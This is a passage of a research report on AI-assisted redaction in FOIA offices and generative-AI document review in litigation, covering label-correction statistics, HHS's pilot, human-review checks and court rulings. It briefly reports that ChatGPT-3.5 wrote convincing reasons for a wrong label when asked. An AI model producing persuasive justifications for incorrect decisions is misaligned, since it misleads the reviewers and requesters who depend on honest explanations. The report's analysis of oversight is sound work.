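Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to comparisons and regressions. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method, and Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give its formula. The analyst first predicts, partly from the model's output, how likely an expert would be to put each document in the category. A document that no expert reads keeps this prediction as its value. A document that an expert does read gets:

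value = prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose the prediction is 0.7 and each document has a 10% chance of selection. If no expert reads the document, its value is 0.7. If an expert reads and rejects it, its value is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.1, or −6.3. If the expert accepts it, its value is 3.7. These last two values make no sense as labels for single documents, but each correction also represents nine similar documents that nobody read. Means and comparisons calculated from all the values are therefore right on average, even if the model is biased.

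The method requires a random sample in which each document's chance of selection is known, and it treats the expert's label as the truth. Chew and Williams relax the second requirement for projects in which ordinary reviewers label the sample and a senior expert checks only part of it. The expert must check the disputed documents and a random selection of those on which the reviewers agree. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, using the reviewers' imperfect labels along with the expert's reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone. FOIA offices have a similar arrangement when an attorney re-reads only some of the staff's decisions, but appealed decisions are not a random sample.

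Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. A hundred human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. An agency that can get only a hundred expert labels may do best to report the result from those alone, with its wide interval.

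Saving the model's probabilities instead of only its yes-or-no answers may also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can materially affect how much the model's output adds to the human labels. With only yes-or-no answers, an analyst cannot distinguish a sentence with a 51% probability from one with a 99% probability.

### Training a classifier on uncorrected labels

Correcting the totals does not correct the individual labels, which matters when a team trains a cheaper classifier on those labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) compares the same small classifier trained on human labels and on labels from two small Qwen models. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 across categories, for the larger Qwen model, which had 7 billion parameters.

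| Task | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 79.4 | 60.6 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 75.2 | 56.5 |

The loss was small for film reviews and large for the two harder tasks, where some categories were rare. Both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels did worst on the rare categories, which is a bad sign for privilege review. Training on the model's labels also made the classifiers less stable. Across five training runs on the manifestos, 82% of predictions stayed the same with human labels, but only 30% did with the larger model's labels.

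After a point, adding more model-made labels brought little improvement. Lu and Smith explain this by dividing the classifier's error into two parts. One comes from errors in the language model's labels, and the other comes from having a limited number of training examples. More examples reduce only the second part.

Lu and Smith had some success when they asked the language model to label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and had people relabel the texts whose labels changed. On the manifestos, this raised macro-F1 from 60.6 to 78.0, close to the score with human labels. Replacing the labels the model seemed least certain about raised it only to 62.5. The labelling models were small and are now out of date, so a current model's labels would probably lower scores less on these tasks. But labels that don't change can still be wrong, so before anyone trains a model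 on them, experts also need to check a random sample.

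## How agencies use the labels and how staff check them

In a FOIA office, an analyst usually sees a model's label as a highlighted passage with a suggestion to black it out. What the requester receives depends on the software's mistakes and how many of them the analyst corrects.

### How an analyst handles a suggestion

MITRE, whose researchers relabelled the Clinton sentences, built its BERT classifier into a program called the FOIA Assistant. By 2023 several federal agencies were testing it. An analyst opens a PDF and sees suggested redactions in colour: red for personal information, blue for deliberative language and green for dollar amounts, which may be confidential business information. The analyst can reject or ignore a suggestion, or accept it by pressing the space bar. If the software has missed something, the analyst draws a box around the passage and chooses an exemption. Clicking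 "Release" creates a new PDF with the redactions.

Three FOIA specialists with a combined 29 years of experience helped design the program. They wanted help noticing sensitive material, not software that seemed to automate their professional judgement. When they explained past redactions, they often relied on facts that were not on the page, such as who had asked for the record and whether it concerned an open investigation. In one exercise they sorted deliberative statements into "likely exempt", "likely not exempt" and a third pile for statements that needed more information. A model that can answer only 1 or 0 cannot mark a statement as needing more information.

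Small design choices affect which mistakes get through. A "Redact All" button accepts every suggestion in a list, so an analyst can search for a phone number that appears 200 times and remove every copy at once. That saves a lot of time, but if the first decision is wrong, so are the other 199. In the FOIA Assistant, a suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it, so an analyst who overlooks one releases the passage. If software applies the redactions first and leaves the analyst to undo the bad ones, any bad redaction the analyst overlooks stays in place.

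Some errors happen before the text reaches the classifier. PDFs often store text in fragments that are out of reading order, and many extraction programs mix up the columns on a two-column page, so the classifier receives scrambled sentences. The 2023 version of the FOIA Assistant also could not handle pages that were only images. A program like this should list the pages it could not read properly, because an analyst may assume that a page without highlights has nothing to redact.

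### Use across the federal government

In early 2025 the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, asked agencies about their use of AI, and 18.6% of those that responded said they were using AI or machine learning to process requests. Baron and Wilczek explain that most of this was ordinary e-discovery software, which searches for keywords, removes duplicates and redacts Social Security and telephone numbers. It is less clear how many agencies used technology-assisted review (TAR) to find responsive records. The 18.6% is therefore not the share of agencies that let language models propose exemptions.

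A few agencies had tried or planned more ambitious tools. MuckRock, a news site and records-request service, reported in 2024 that the State Department had trained a model on past human decisions to help declassify diplomatic cables. The National Archives had planned a system that would search for records similar to a request and redact sensitive information automatically, but budget constraints delayed its work on such tools.

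Plans had grown considerably by September 2026, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department was using Microsoft's, and the Justice Department was using software from Veritone. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was developing its own tool, FRED, with a contractor the article does not name. Employees would still review the software's recommendations. The government expected the tools to "significantly reduce" processing times.

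Agencies are adopting these tools while losing the staff who would check them. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) cites OGIS figures showing that the Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff and the Treasury lost 39%. In focus groups with 52 federal FOIA professionals in early 2026, participants said they wanted AI-assisted redaction, so some of the demand comes from FOIA staff as well as from political leaders and vendors.

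### The health department's pilot

HHS has published more about its tool than the news reports give about the others. On 24 November 2026, it launched Radical Transparency, a searchable website with tens of thousands of government records (HHS, 2026). Six days later, *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) covered both the launch and the department's FOIA pilot.

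HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes the software, which the department calls "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". The overview does not identify the underlying model or the contractor, or say whether this is FRED. The software handles records from search to delivery. It finds duplicates, helps decide which records are responsive, and proposes redactions for privacy, commercial information and other reasons the law allows. It also gives a reason for each decision. HHS says that human analysts review and approve all the software's suggestions.

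In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes and applied 148,813 redactions, or about 1,620 pages an hour and 11 redactions a page. In another, it processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes. It also processed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in under two and a half minutes, but a job of 231,457 cells took "a few days". At the same speed, the larger job would have taken about 33 minutes. Some cells contained more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference, but HHS does not break down the time.

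These speeds leave out the human review. If an analyst spent five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions, checking them would take 207 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. Ten analysts who had to finish in one day would have less than two seconds per redaction. Many redactions are probably repeats of the same name or number, so one decision could cover a large group. But analysts also have to read the rest of each page for anything the software missed, which would take another 218 hours at a minute a page. HHS estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken many reviewer-days, but it does not report how long staff spent checking the software's work, so nobody outside the department can calculate how much time the software saved.

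### What "under 5%" leaves out

HHS reports that records submitted for its review have met a standard of less than a 5% error rate. It does not define an error or state what the 5% is a percentage of. Applied to the 13,089-page test, purely as an illustration, a rate of exactly 5% could mean any of these:

| What the 5% might measure | Errors in the test |
|---|---|
| Redactions that should not have been made | 7,441 passages wrongly blacked out |
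| Exempt passages that the software missed | About 7,800 passages left visible |
| Pages with at least one error | 654 pages |
| Documents with at least one error | 55 documents |

The second row assumes that all 148,813 redactions were correct. The published rate is a maximum, so the true numbers could be much lower. The rate may also come from other records, and it seems to describe the software's output before analysts corrected it, so some of the errors would never reach a requester. Still, the first reading would mean more than one wrong redaction for every two pages, while the last would mean that 95% of the documents had no errors.

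HHS reports in its overview that staff found no name, personal address or identifying number that the software had left visible "in the pages manually reviewed". This is encouraging, but HHS does not say how many pages they reviewed or how it chose them. If staff checked 100 random pages and found no misses, as many as 3% of all the pages, or about 390, could still plausibly contain one. If they checked 1,000 and found none, the figure would be about 39. The wording also suggests that staff checked only some of the pages in this test, although HHS says that analysts approve every suggestion. Perhaps the department never meant to release the test output, or perhaps analysts read the suggestions without reading every page in full.

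A program could also get this result by blacking out every name it finds. Many names in government records are not exempt. For personal files, the agency has to weigh the person's privacy against the public interest in disclosure, and the name of a senior official who signed a decision often has to stay in. HHS gives no figure for over-redaction, so the test result doesn't show whether the software is excellent or removes far too much.

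The lack of separate results for each exemption matters just as much. Suppose 94% of the redactions were names and numbers, with 1% of them wrong, and the other 6% were deliberative passages, with 46% of them wrong, the error rate of Larooij and Graus's best Qwen prompt on the Clinton sentences. The overall error rate would be 3.7%, still under 5%, even though the software had wrongly blacked out about 4,100 passages as deliberative. HHS may well use a much stronger model than Qwen. But the easy redactions are so numerous that the overall error rate can't show how well the model performs on the hard ones.

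### How suggestions change the reviewer's work

The main experimental evidence that suggestions help comes from a 2020 study by Graham McDonald and colleagues at the University of Glasgow. They tested how people reviewed documents for sensitive information when they could see a classifier's predictions. Even a moderately accurate classifier made the reviewers significantly faster and more accurate on average. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 0.7, compared with 0.5 for flagging every document.

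The MITRE researchers cite this result in support of the FOIA Assistant because their BERT classifier had a balanced accuracy between 0.72 and 0.80 on deliberative sentences. The figure for Qwen's best prompt was about 0.76. But MITRE left a test with its own reviewers for later, and classifiers with the same balanced accuracy can create very different amounts of work for reviewers. If 100 of 1,000 passages are exempt, a classifier with 60% recall and 80% specificity misses 40 exempt passages and raises 180 false alarms. One with 80% recall and 60% specificity has the same balanced accuracy, 0.7, but misses 20 and raises 360 false alarms.

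An average improvement can also hide over-reliance. Suppose reviewers working alone judge 75% of passages correctly, whether or not the software would have got them right. They then get suggestions that are right 80% of the time. When the suggestion is right, they are now right 95% of the time, but when it is wrong they are right only 40% of the time:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

The staff's overall accuracy has risen from 75% to 84%, and the agency would reasonably count the tool as a success. But on the fifth of passages where the software is wrong, their accuracy has fallen from 75% to 40%. These errors will also tend to occur on the same kinds of passage in every file, whereas two people working alone would make somewhat different mistakes.

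Yildirim cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, as a reason to doubt that human checks will catch AI errors in government. The evidence from litigation is mixed. In the opioid review, an expert changed ten decisions after reading aiR's reasons, which may or may not have been deference. But in Cormack and Grossman's re-analysis of the same documents, contract lawyers rejected many of aiR's correct labels, which is the opposite problem. Neither result comes from FOIA analysts, who have different training and much longer queues, so an agency has to measure how its own staff respond to the labels.

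The most direct way to measure the tool's effect is to choose at random which documents come with suggestions, then time the analysts on documents with and without them. Senior reviewers who don't know which documents had suggestions then check the results. This would show how much time the tool saves and whether it changes the number of missed and unnecessary redactions. It would be cheap for an agency already running a pilot.

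### Keeping the human check real

Once a tool is in daily use, an agency can track how often analysts override its suggestions, but this rate is informative only if the agency knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. In a collection like the Clinton one, Qwen with its best prompt would flag about 424 of 1,000 sentences, and 194 of those flags would be wrong. An analyst who caught every wrong flag would therefore override 46% of the suggestions. An analyst who overrides only 9% of them is accepting many incorrect redactions.

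The table compares two imaginary analysts working with these suggestions. The careful analyst rejects 90% of the false alarms and finds about half of the passages the software missed. The hurried analyst rejects 20% of the false alarms and finds three of the missed passages. Neither rejects a correct suggestion.

| | Software alone | Careful analyst | Hurried analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions rejected | None | 175 (41%) | 39 (9%) |
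| Ordinary sentences withheld | 194 | 19 | 155 |
| Deliberative sentences released | 57 | 29 | 54 |
| Share of redactions that are wrong | 46% | 7% | 40% |
| Share of deliberative sentences missed | 20% | 10% | 19% |

In both cases, an agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every suggestion, but the hurried analyst's output is nearly the same as the software's.

Analysts with a high override rate may be rejecting correct suggestions, and the expected rate also changes with the file. To find out whether analysts' decisions are correct, the agency needs a blind second review. It gives clean copies of a random sample of finished pages to another analyst, who cannot see the highlights or the first analyst's decisions. A third person settles the differences. A 2% sample of the HHS test would be 262 pages with about 3,000 redactions. That is plenty for checking names and numbers,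 but if 6% of the redactions were deliberative, the sample would contain only about 180 of them, so the agency should add more pages from policy files.

Planted test documents measure attention more directly. A supervisor takes records on which experts have already agreed, adds some wrong suggestions, removes some correct ones and puts the records in the normal queue. If analysts catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. At a 70% catch rate, about 58 of the 194 false alarms above would get through. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a statistic marked as an opinion, because absurd suggestions are too easy to spot. Staff should know that the tests exist, and the supervisor must keep the altered copies out of any release. Coyle (2026), in *AI Meets FOIA Law*, proposes that AI systems make a new copy for redaction and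 never alter the stored original, which would help here too. Coyle also wants each redaction to be labeled with its exemption, which agencies need to calculate a separate error rate for each exemption.

Whatever method it uses, the agency should report missed passages and unnecessary redactions separately, because a combined error rate would not show whether the software should redact more or less. A single release can have both problems. When the government released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, critics complained about needless redactions, and the same files exposed information about victims.

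If the checks show that analysts accept too many of the software's suggestions, the agency can change the order of work. Analysts could mark up deliberative passages themselves before seeing the suggestions, then compare the two. This keeps their first reading independent but saves little reading time, so it makes no sense for phone numbers. HHS describes nearly the reverse arrangement, in which the software speeds up the first level of review so that analysts can concentrate on nuanced decisions at the second. If nobody reads the records before the software marks them up, reviewers make all their judgements after seeing its suggestions.

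### Backlogs, risk tiers and missing guidance

The case for accepting some of this risk is that the present system works badly. Baron and Wilczek cite a lawsuit in which the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, argued that it needed until 2074 to process one request. They imagine a future in which an AI agent for each request discusses the scope with the requester, searches for records, sends samples and explains the redactions. In March 2026 they knew of no agency using such an agent for FOIA. They answer the complaint that AI is a black box by pointing out that human review is opaque too. Requesters wait for years and often get poor explanations of what the agency searched or why it redacted a passage.

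That reply has some merit. Two attorneys read the same Clinton batch and marked 37% and 51% of it exempt, and a requester who received only the result would not have known which standard applied. The fair comparison is between reviewers with the software and reviewers without it. But the opacity of human decisions is a weak reason to add a second opaque step, unless the agency measures the results when reviewers use the software.

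Baron and Wilczek are more cautious about foreseeable harm and think judging it may be "a bridge too far" for today's AI. OGIS similarly considers AI no substitute for a FOIA professional's judgement on exemptions or harm.

In *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, Baron sees a nearer-term use for language models in writing letters to requesters. He found ChatGPT-3.5's explanations at least as good as those in typical agency letters, and he expects newer models to do better. That would be an improvement for people who now get only an exemption number. However, ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote convincing reasons for the wrong label when asked to, so a better letter does not guarantee that the decision is right. Baron would require people to review both the exemption decisions and the explanations. He also argues that agencies should not use AI as a reason to eliminate FOIA staff.

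Adam Marshall's proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts FOIA tasks by how likely AI is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Acknowledging a request, telling the requester where the request is in the queue and removing duplicates are low-risk, because AI does them well and mistakes have no serious consequences. The highest-risk tasks are the decisions at the core of the Act, including whether an exemption applies. Marshall wants agencies to mitigate the most severe risks and to test whether each tool gets more non-exempt information to the public faster.

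Judging risk by both likelihood and severity avoids the common mistake of treating redactions as low-risk because they are legally simple. Finding a victim's name in a file requires little legal judgement, but missing it once may do lasting harm. The danger grows if HHS uses its software, as planned, to publish records before anyone requests them, because a missed name would go straight onto a public website. Unnecessary redactions in such records may attract less scrutiny, because no requester is waiting for the records.

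In 2024 a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, called on the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI in FOIA work. According to Marshall, the department had not done so by the end of September 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo on AI requires extra steps for "high-impact" uses, but it does not include FOIA processing among the categories it presumes to be high-impact. Marshall considers that a mistake. The omission is odd, since these tools can determine what the public learns about the government.

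Other work has also been slow. The FOIA Advisory Committee recommended in 2024 that agencies publish requests for information on AI tools for FOIA, and OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2025 Report for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) still listed this as pending. In July 2026 the committee left the task of evaluating what AI could contribute to its successors, who serve until 2028. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* reports that the legal scholar Ronald Capaldi has called for audits of the algorithms agencies use on requests.

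The committee's members also warn that more staff and technology will do only half the job if the result is "nothing more than quicker denials". David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the *Post* that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Measuring pages processed per hour would not reveal either outcome. An agency could guard against both by publishing, alongside its speed figures, the share of redactions under each exemption that blind reviewers would have released.

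## What courts and requesters can check

Agencies and law firms can run all these checks and keep the results to themselves. The kind of case determines what an outsider can demand. In a civil lawsuit, a party that doubts the other side's labels usually has to point to a gap in the documents it received before a judge will order the other side to disclose its error rates. In a FOIA lawsuit, the agency has to justify whatever it withheld.

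### Schulte v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had monopolised its market and overcharged them. The case's ESI protocol, an order that sets the rules for searching and handing over electronically stored information, required a party to disclose any plan to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the parties had negotiated the protocol in 2023 and it did not cover generative AI.

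According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings on May 15, 2026, and said it would run Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. Eight days later, the plaintiffs asked for more detail. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of aiR's answers. aiR was to review 204,444 documents.

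The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 custodians. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's labels. Beeler denied all of these requests in an order filed on July 1.

*Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), a post on the trade blog eDiscovery Today, quotes Beeler's reasons. The plaintiffs' concern about the search strings "might be warranted" if they had shown that the strings were too narrow, but they had not argued this. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes. Beeler told the parties to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to raise the issue with the court again if the two sides could not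 agree.

The plaintiffs had a point, because a sample of the 204,444 documents cannot include anything the search strings removed. But they could have challenged the strings directly, for example by proposing extra terms and asking how many more documents each one matched.

Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the plaintiffs' request for the error figures. First, LinkedIn had met its obligations under the protocol, because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed it. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how the other side searched for documents. Beeler followed an earlier ruling that a party can get this by showing a specific deficiency in what it received, but not by "mere speculation". The plaintiffs identified only one deficiency, the size of the document set.

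Courts disfavour discovery on discovery partly because it is rarely worth the cost, but cost is a weak objection here. LinkedIn's staff were already sampling each category and could probably have calculated an elusion rate with little extra work. A better objection is that the figures would have led to a new dispute about how LinkedIn drew its samples, which the protocol did not require it to share.

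Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, describes Schulte as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. Peck is a former judge who wrote the 2012 opinion that first approved technology-assisted review (TAR). Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, point out that Beeler did not declare any approval. Their reading is safer because the plaintiffs never objected to aiR making the final decisions, so Beeler did not have to rule on it, and the order does not bind other judges.

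According to ComplexDiscovery, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta. It accepted AI that supplements human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that complex.

### Courts that required more

The Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled how Uber would search for documents in a group of lawsuits over sexual assaults on passengers. Uber planned to use a trained classifier to rank documents for its lawyers to read. The court made Uber disclose its recall, the prevalence of responsive documents, and the counts behind both. The plaintiffs' reviewers could also label every non-privileged document in Uber's validation sample without seeing Uber's labels, and take any unresolved disagreements to the court. This is a stronger check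 than disclosing recall alone, because it can reveal if Uber's lawyers misunderstood which documents were responsive.

The court let Uber apply search terms before the classifier, as Beeler later let LinkedIn do. But it told the parties to agree on how to measure end-to-end recall, which accounts for responsive documents lost to search terms, software and human reviewers together. It refused to set a minimum recall. A review with recall below 70% could be adequate, and one with recall of 70% to 80% could be inadequate, depending on how many documents it had missed and what was in them.

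The 2025 ruling in *In re Insulin Pricing* concerned which documents belong in the sample. The defendant Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had been through quality control, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was concerned that this could make the results "opaque and potentially unreliable", and ordered a sample from the full set of documents in the TAR review. A similar exclusion had produced the misleading recall figure of 100% in the opioid study. Singh accepted a recall target of 70% or higher, and considered it too early to make Express Scripts reveal which part of the collection each sampled document came from.

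Other judges have been less specific. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* quotes a 2025 ruling, in a copyright case against Stability AI, that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates in Washington sided with the plaintiffs on July 10, 2026, in disputes over search methods, TAR transparency and validation. Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal courts have not defined successful e-discovery often enough or in general enough terms, so litigants have no standard for judging their own work.

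The main difference between Schulte and the Uber and insulin rulings is timing. In the Uber and insulin cases, the judges were setting rules for a review that had not yet happened. A requester cannot show a deficiency in documents it has not yet received, so the judge only had to decide which procedure was reasonable. In Schulte the rules already existed, and the plaintiffs wanted more than those rules gave them. The technology mattered much less. The Schulte plaintiffs got less information about LinkedIn's review, in which people checked only samples, than Uber's opponents got about Uber's, in which lawyers read the highest-ranked documents.

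A request made after production has started can still succeed in part. On July 2, 2026, one day after the Schulte order, another magistrate judge in the same district partly granted such a request in a different case, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought information from Uber. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that it had labelled non-responsive in its classifier's initial training set. The judge refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, explain that the FTC had objected to the scope of Uber's production and that the sample would show how Uber had trained the software.

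If 15 documents in a sample of 300 are responsive, Uber probably mislabelled between 3% and 8% of the "non-responsive" documents in that training set. If none are, the rate is probably below 1%. LinkedIn had no training set, so its opponents could not have asked for the same kind of sample. The closest equivalent would be a random sample of the documents that aiR labelled not responsive, which would also give them an elusion estimate.

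### Negotiating for the figures

Six days after the Schulte order, a third magistrate judge in the district entered a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had agreed on. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party using AI for review must disclose the model and its version, how it selected the documents, which file types it left out, and every prompt. If it changes a prompt, it must send the other side a marked-up copy within three business days. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%, estimated from a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points.

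That standard is less strict than it seems. A margin of two points requires a sample of about 2,400 documents if the parties assume nothing about the elusion rate, but only about 280 if they assume it will be 3%. A low elusion rate also doesn't guarantee high recall, as the opioid study showed, so anyone negotiating a similar clause should ask for a recall estimate too.

ACEDS sees Schulte and Cerebras as evidence that judges in the same district disagree about whether generative AI review counts as TAR. This reads too much into Cerebras, because the judge there approved an agreement and did not have to resolve a dispute. ACEDS is right, though, that a party that wants elusion rates and prompts should negotiate for them at the start, when a judge may also be willing to order validation if the talks fail.

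### Finding a gap without the error rates

Under Schulte, a requester must show that documents are missing before it can see the elusion rate, which it may need to find out that they are missing. Only the producing party has the data to calculate the rate. Beeler answered that the requester should look for specific problems in what it has received. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing custodians and email threads.

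A requester can estimate a review's recall by checking whether the production includes relevant documents obtained from another source. Suppose a plaintiff obtains 50 relevant emails from a company that corresponded with the defendant, and the defendant produced only 32 of them. That suggests a recall of 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 76%. The estimate is rough, because the defendant may have legitimately deleted some of the emails, and emails to outsiders may be easier or harder to label than internal ones. But it is much more specific evidence than a complaint about the number of documents in the review.

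The method works poorly for internal documents, which are often the most important. If a model missed every message that used an internal code name for a product, no outside company would have copies to compare. Beeler's answer is therefore adequate for large, visible failures but not for omissions like this one, where the requester depends on whatever validation the protocol requires and on the other side's lawyers doing their job.

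### What the lawyer's signature means

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every response to a discovery request. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response is consistent with the rules and has no improper purpose. If the signer breaks this rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction.

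The 2024 Uber order refers to a duty to "certify complete production", which goes further than Rule 26(g). The rule's words "complete and correct" apply to information that parties must disclose without a request. A lawyer responding to a request does not guarantee that the production contains every responsive document, and does not have to read every document.

ComplexDiscovery argues that when a model makes the final decisions, whether lawyers made a reasonable inquiry depends mainly on how they designed the prompt, drew the samples and recorded the validation. A lawyer who had audited the whole collection could defend the signature much more easily than one who relied on a vendor's recall figure from a different case.

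Rule 26(g) gives lawyers a reason to measure errors even when nobody can make them share the results. Lawyers may still be tempted not to measure them, because if they never calculate recall, they have no embarrassing figure to disclose later. The rule discourages this only if they think a judge might eventually ask what they did.

### Prompts and generated reasons

The instructions lawyers write for human reviewers are usually protected as attorney work product. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts the same way, but consider it an open question whether courts will agree. It is also unclear whether a requester could get the score, explanation and counter-arguments aiR generates for each document.

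Rulings on other uses of AI offer limited guidance. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert witness used to prepare a report. The court has put that order on hold while it considers the group's objection, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). Three months earlier, a Michigan court refused a demand for everything about a plaintiff's use of AI in her case, calling it "a fishing expedition", as JD Supra's *Landmark AI Rulings Impacting All* reports. A prompt used for document review is probably closer to the Michigan case, because a reviewing lawyer, unlike an expert, does not give evidence or have to defend the method behind it.

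A prompt could show a requester that the definition of responsiveness was too narrow, perhaps because it left out a product's earlier name, but not how often the model mislabelled documents that the definition covered. A requester who can get either the prompt or the results of a blind sample, but not both, should ask for the sample results.

### Privileged documents produced by mistake

A responding party also risks disclosing privileged documents that the software misses. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that discloses one by mistake in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under the official note to the rule, which is older than today's language models, screening with advanced software may count as reasonable steps.

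The word "may" means the party still has to show that it was careful enough. If its tool let hundreds of privileged documents through and nobody had sampled the documents it hadn't flagged, a judge could easily find that careless. The party would be in a better position if a senior lawyer had labelled a sample without seeing the tool's labels, found the kinds of message the tool was missing, and had people read the remaining messages of those kinds.

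Rule 502(d) lets the court remove most of this uncertainty in advance. The judge can order that disclosing a document in the case does not waive privilege, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. Without an order, an agreement binds only the parties to it. The Cerebras protocol includes a 502(d) clause. The main benefit for an automated review is that the party no longer has to prove it was careful, provided the order protects disclosures regardless of care. If the order only repeats the test in Rule 502(b), the party's care can still be disputed. Whether Rule 502(b) should apply was among the disputes that Bates resolved in July 2026.

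Even with a well-written 502(d) order, the opponent still knows what it has read. The producing party also has to notice the mistake before it can ask for the document back, which is unlikely if its own software labelled the document "not privileged". It may find out only when the opposing lawyer mentions the document. The order makes it reasonable to accept some risk of missing privileged documents, but the review still needs high recall.

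If software wrongly labels documents privileged, the requester has a better chance of finding out, because a party must describe what it withholds as privileged, usually in a list called a privilege log. In July 2026, a federal judge in Washington state said that Amazon's privilege review in an FTC case raised "serious questions" (Wilts, 2026, *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*). The judge ordered Amazon to produce several documents and allowed the FTC to seek a new privilege review. A court could do the same after a careless review done with a language model.

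### Under FOIA, the agency has to justify itself

When a FOIA requester sues, the Act puts the burden of proof on the agency, so the requester does not have to prove that the agency's labels were wrong. The judge decides the matter afresh and can read the records in private. The Department of Justice explains that, for Exemption 5, the agency must show that the type of material is generally protected in civil discovery for similar reasons. In 2013 a federal court in Washington refused to rule for the Department of Homeland Security because the department had not given enough information to show that its records qualified as communications within or between agencies.

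| | Responsiveness in a lawsuit | Privilege in a lawsuit | Exemption 5 in a FOIA suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requester can see | Usually nothing about rejected documents | An entry in a privilege log | A blacked-out passage or a notice of withheld records |
| Who has to make the case | The requester, to get evidence about the review | The party claiming privilege | The agency |
| Whether the requester's need counts | Yes, as part of proportionality | Yes, for some privileges | No |
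| After a mistaken release | No privilege to recover | Rule 502 may preserve the privilege | The Act has no procedure for getting the record back |

The deliberative process privilege protects agencies more under FOIA than in an ordinary lawsuit, where a party with a strong enough need can sometimes overcome it. The Supreme Court has held that the test under FOIA is whether a litigant would routinely get the document, so a requester's need makes no difference.

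Judges in FOIA cases usually rely on sworn statements from agency officials and a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index lists the withheld records or passages, the exemption for each and the reason it applies. Courts may allow an agency to group similar records or use another form of explanation. Most requesters never see an index because they don't normally get one until they sue.

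Requesters are in a weaker position if they think the agency failed to find records or wrongly labelled them non-responsive. The agency has to show that its search was reasonable, but courts presume that a detailed sworn statement is made in good faith, and speculation that other records exist does not rebut that presumption. The Schulte plaintiffs failed to meet a similar standard. An agency that used one model to label both responsiveness and exemptions could therefore face close questioning about the exemption labels but very little about the responsiveness labels.

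As of early December 2026, no published FOIA ruling appears to address exemption labels from a language model or any other automated reviewer. Until one does, agencies have to assume that the ordinary burden applies however they chose the redactions.

### What a model can add to a Vaughn index

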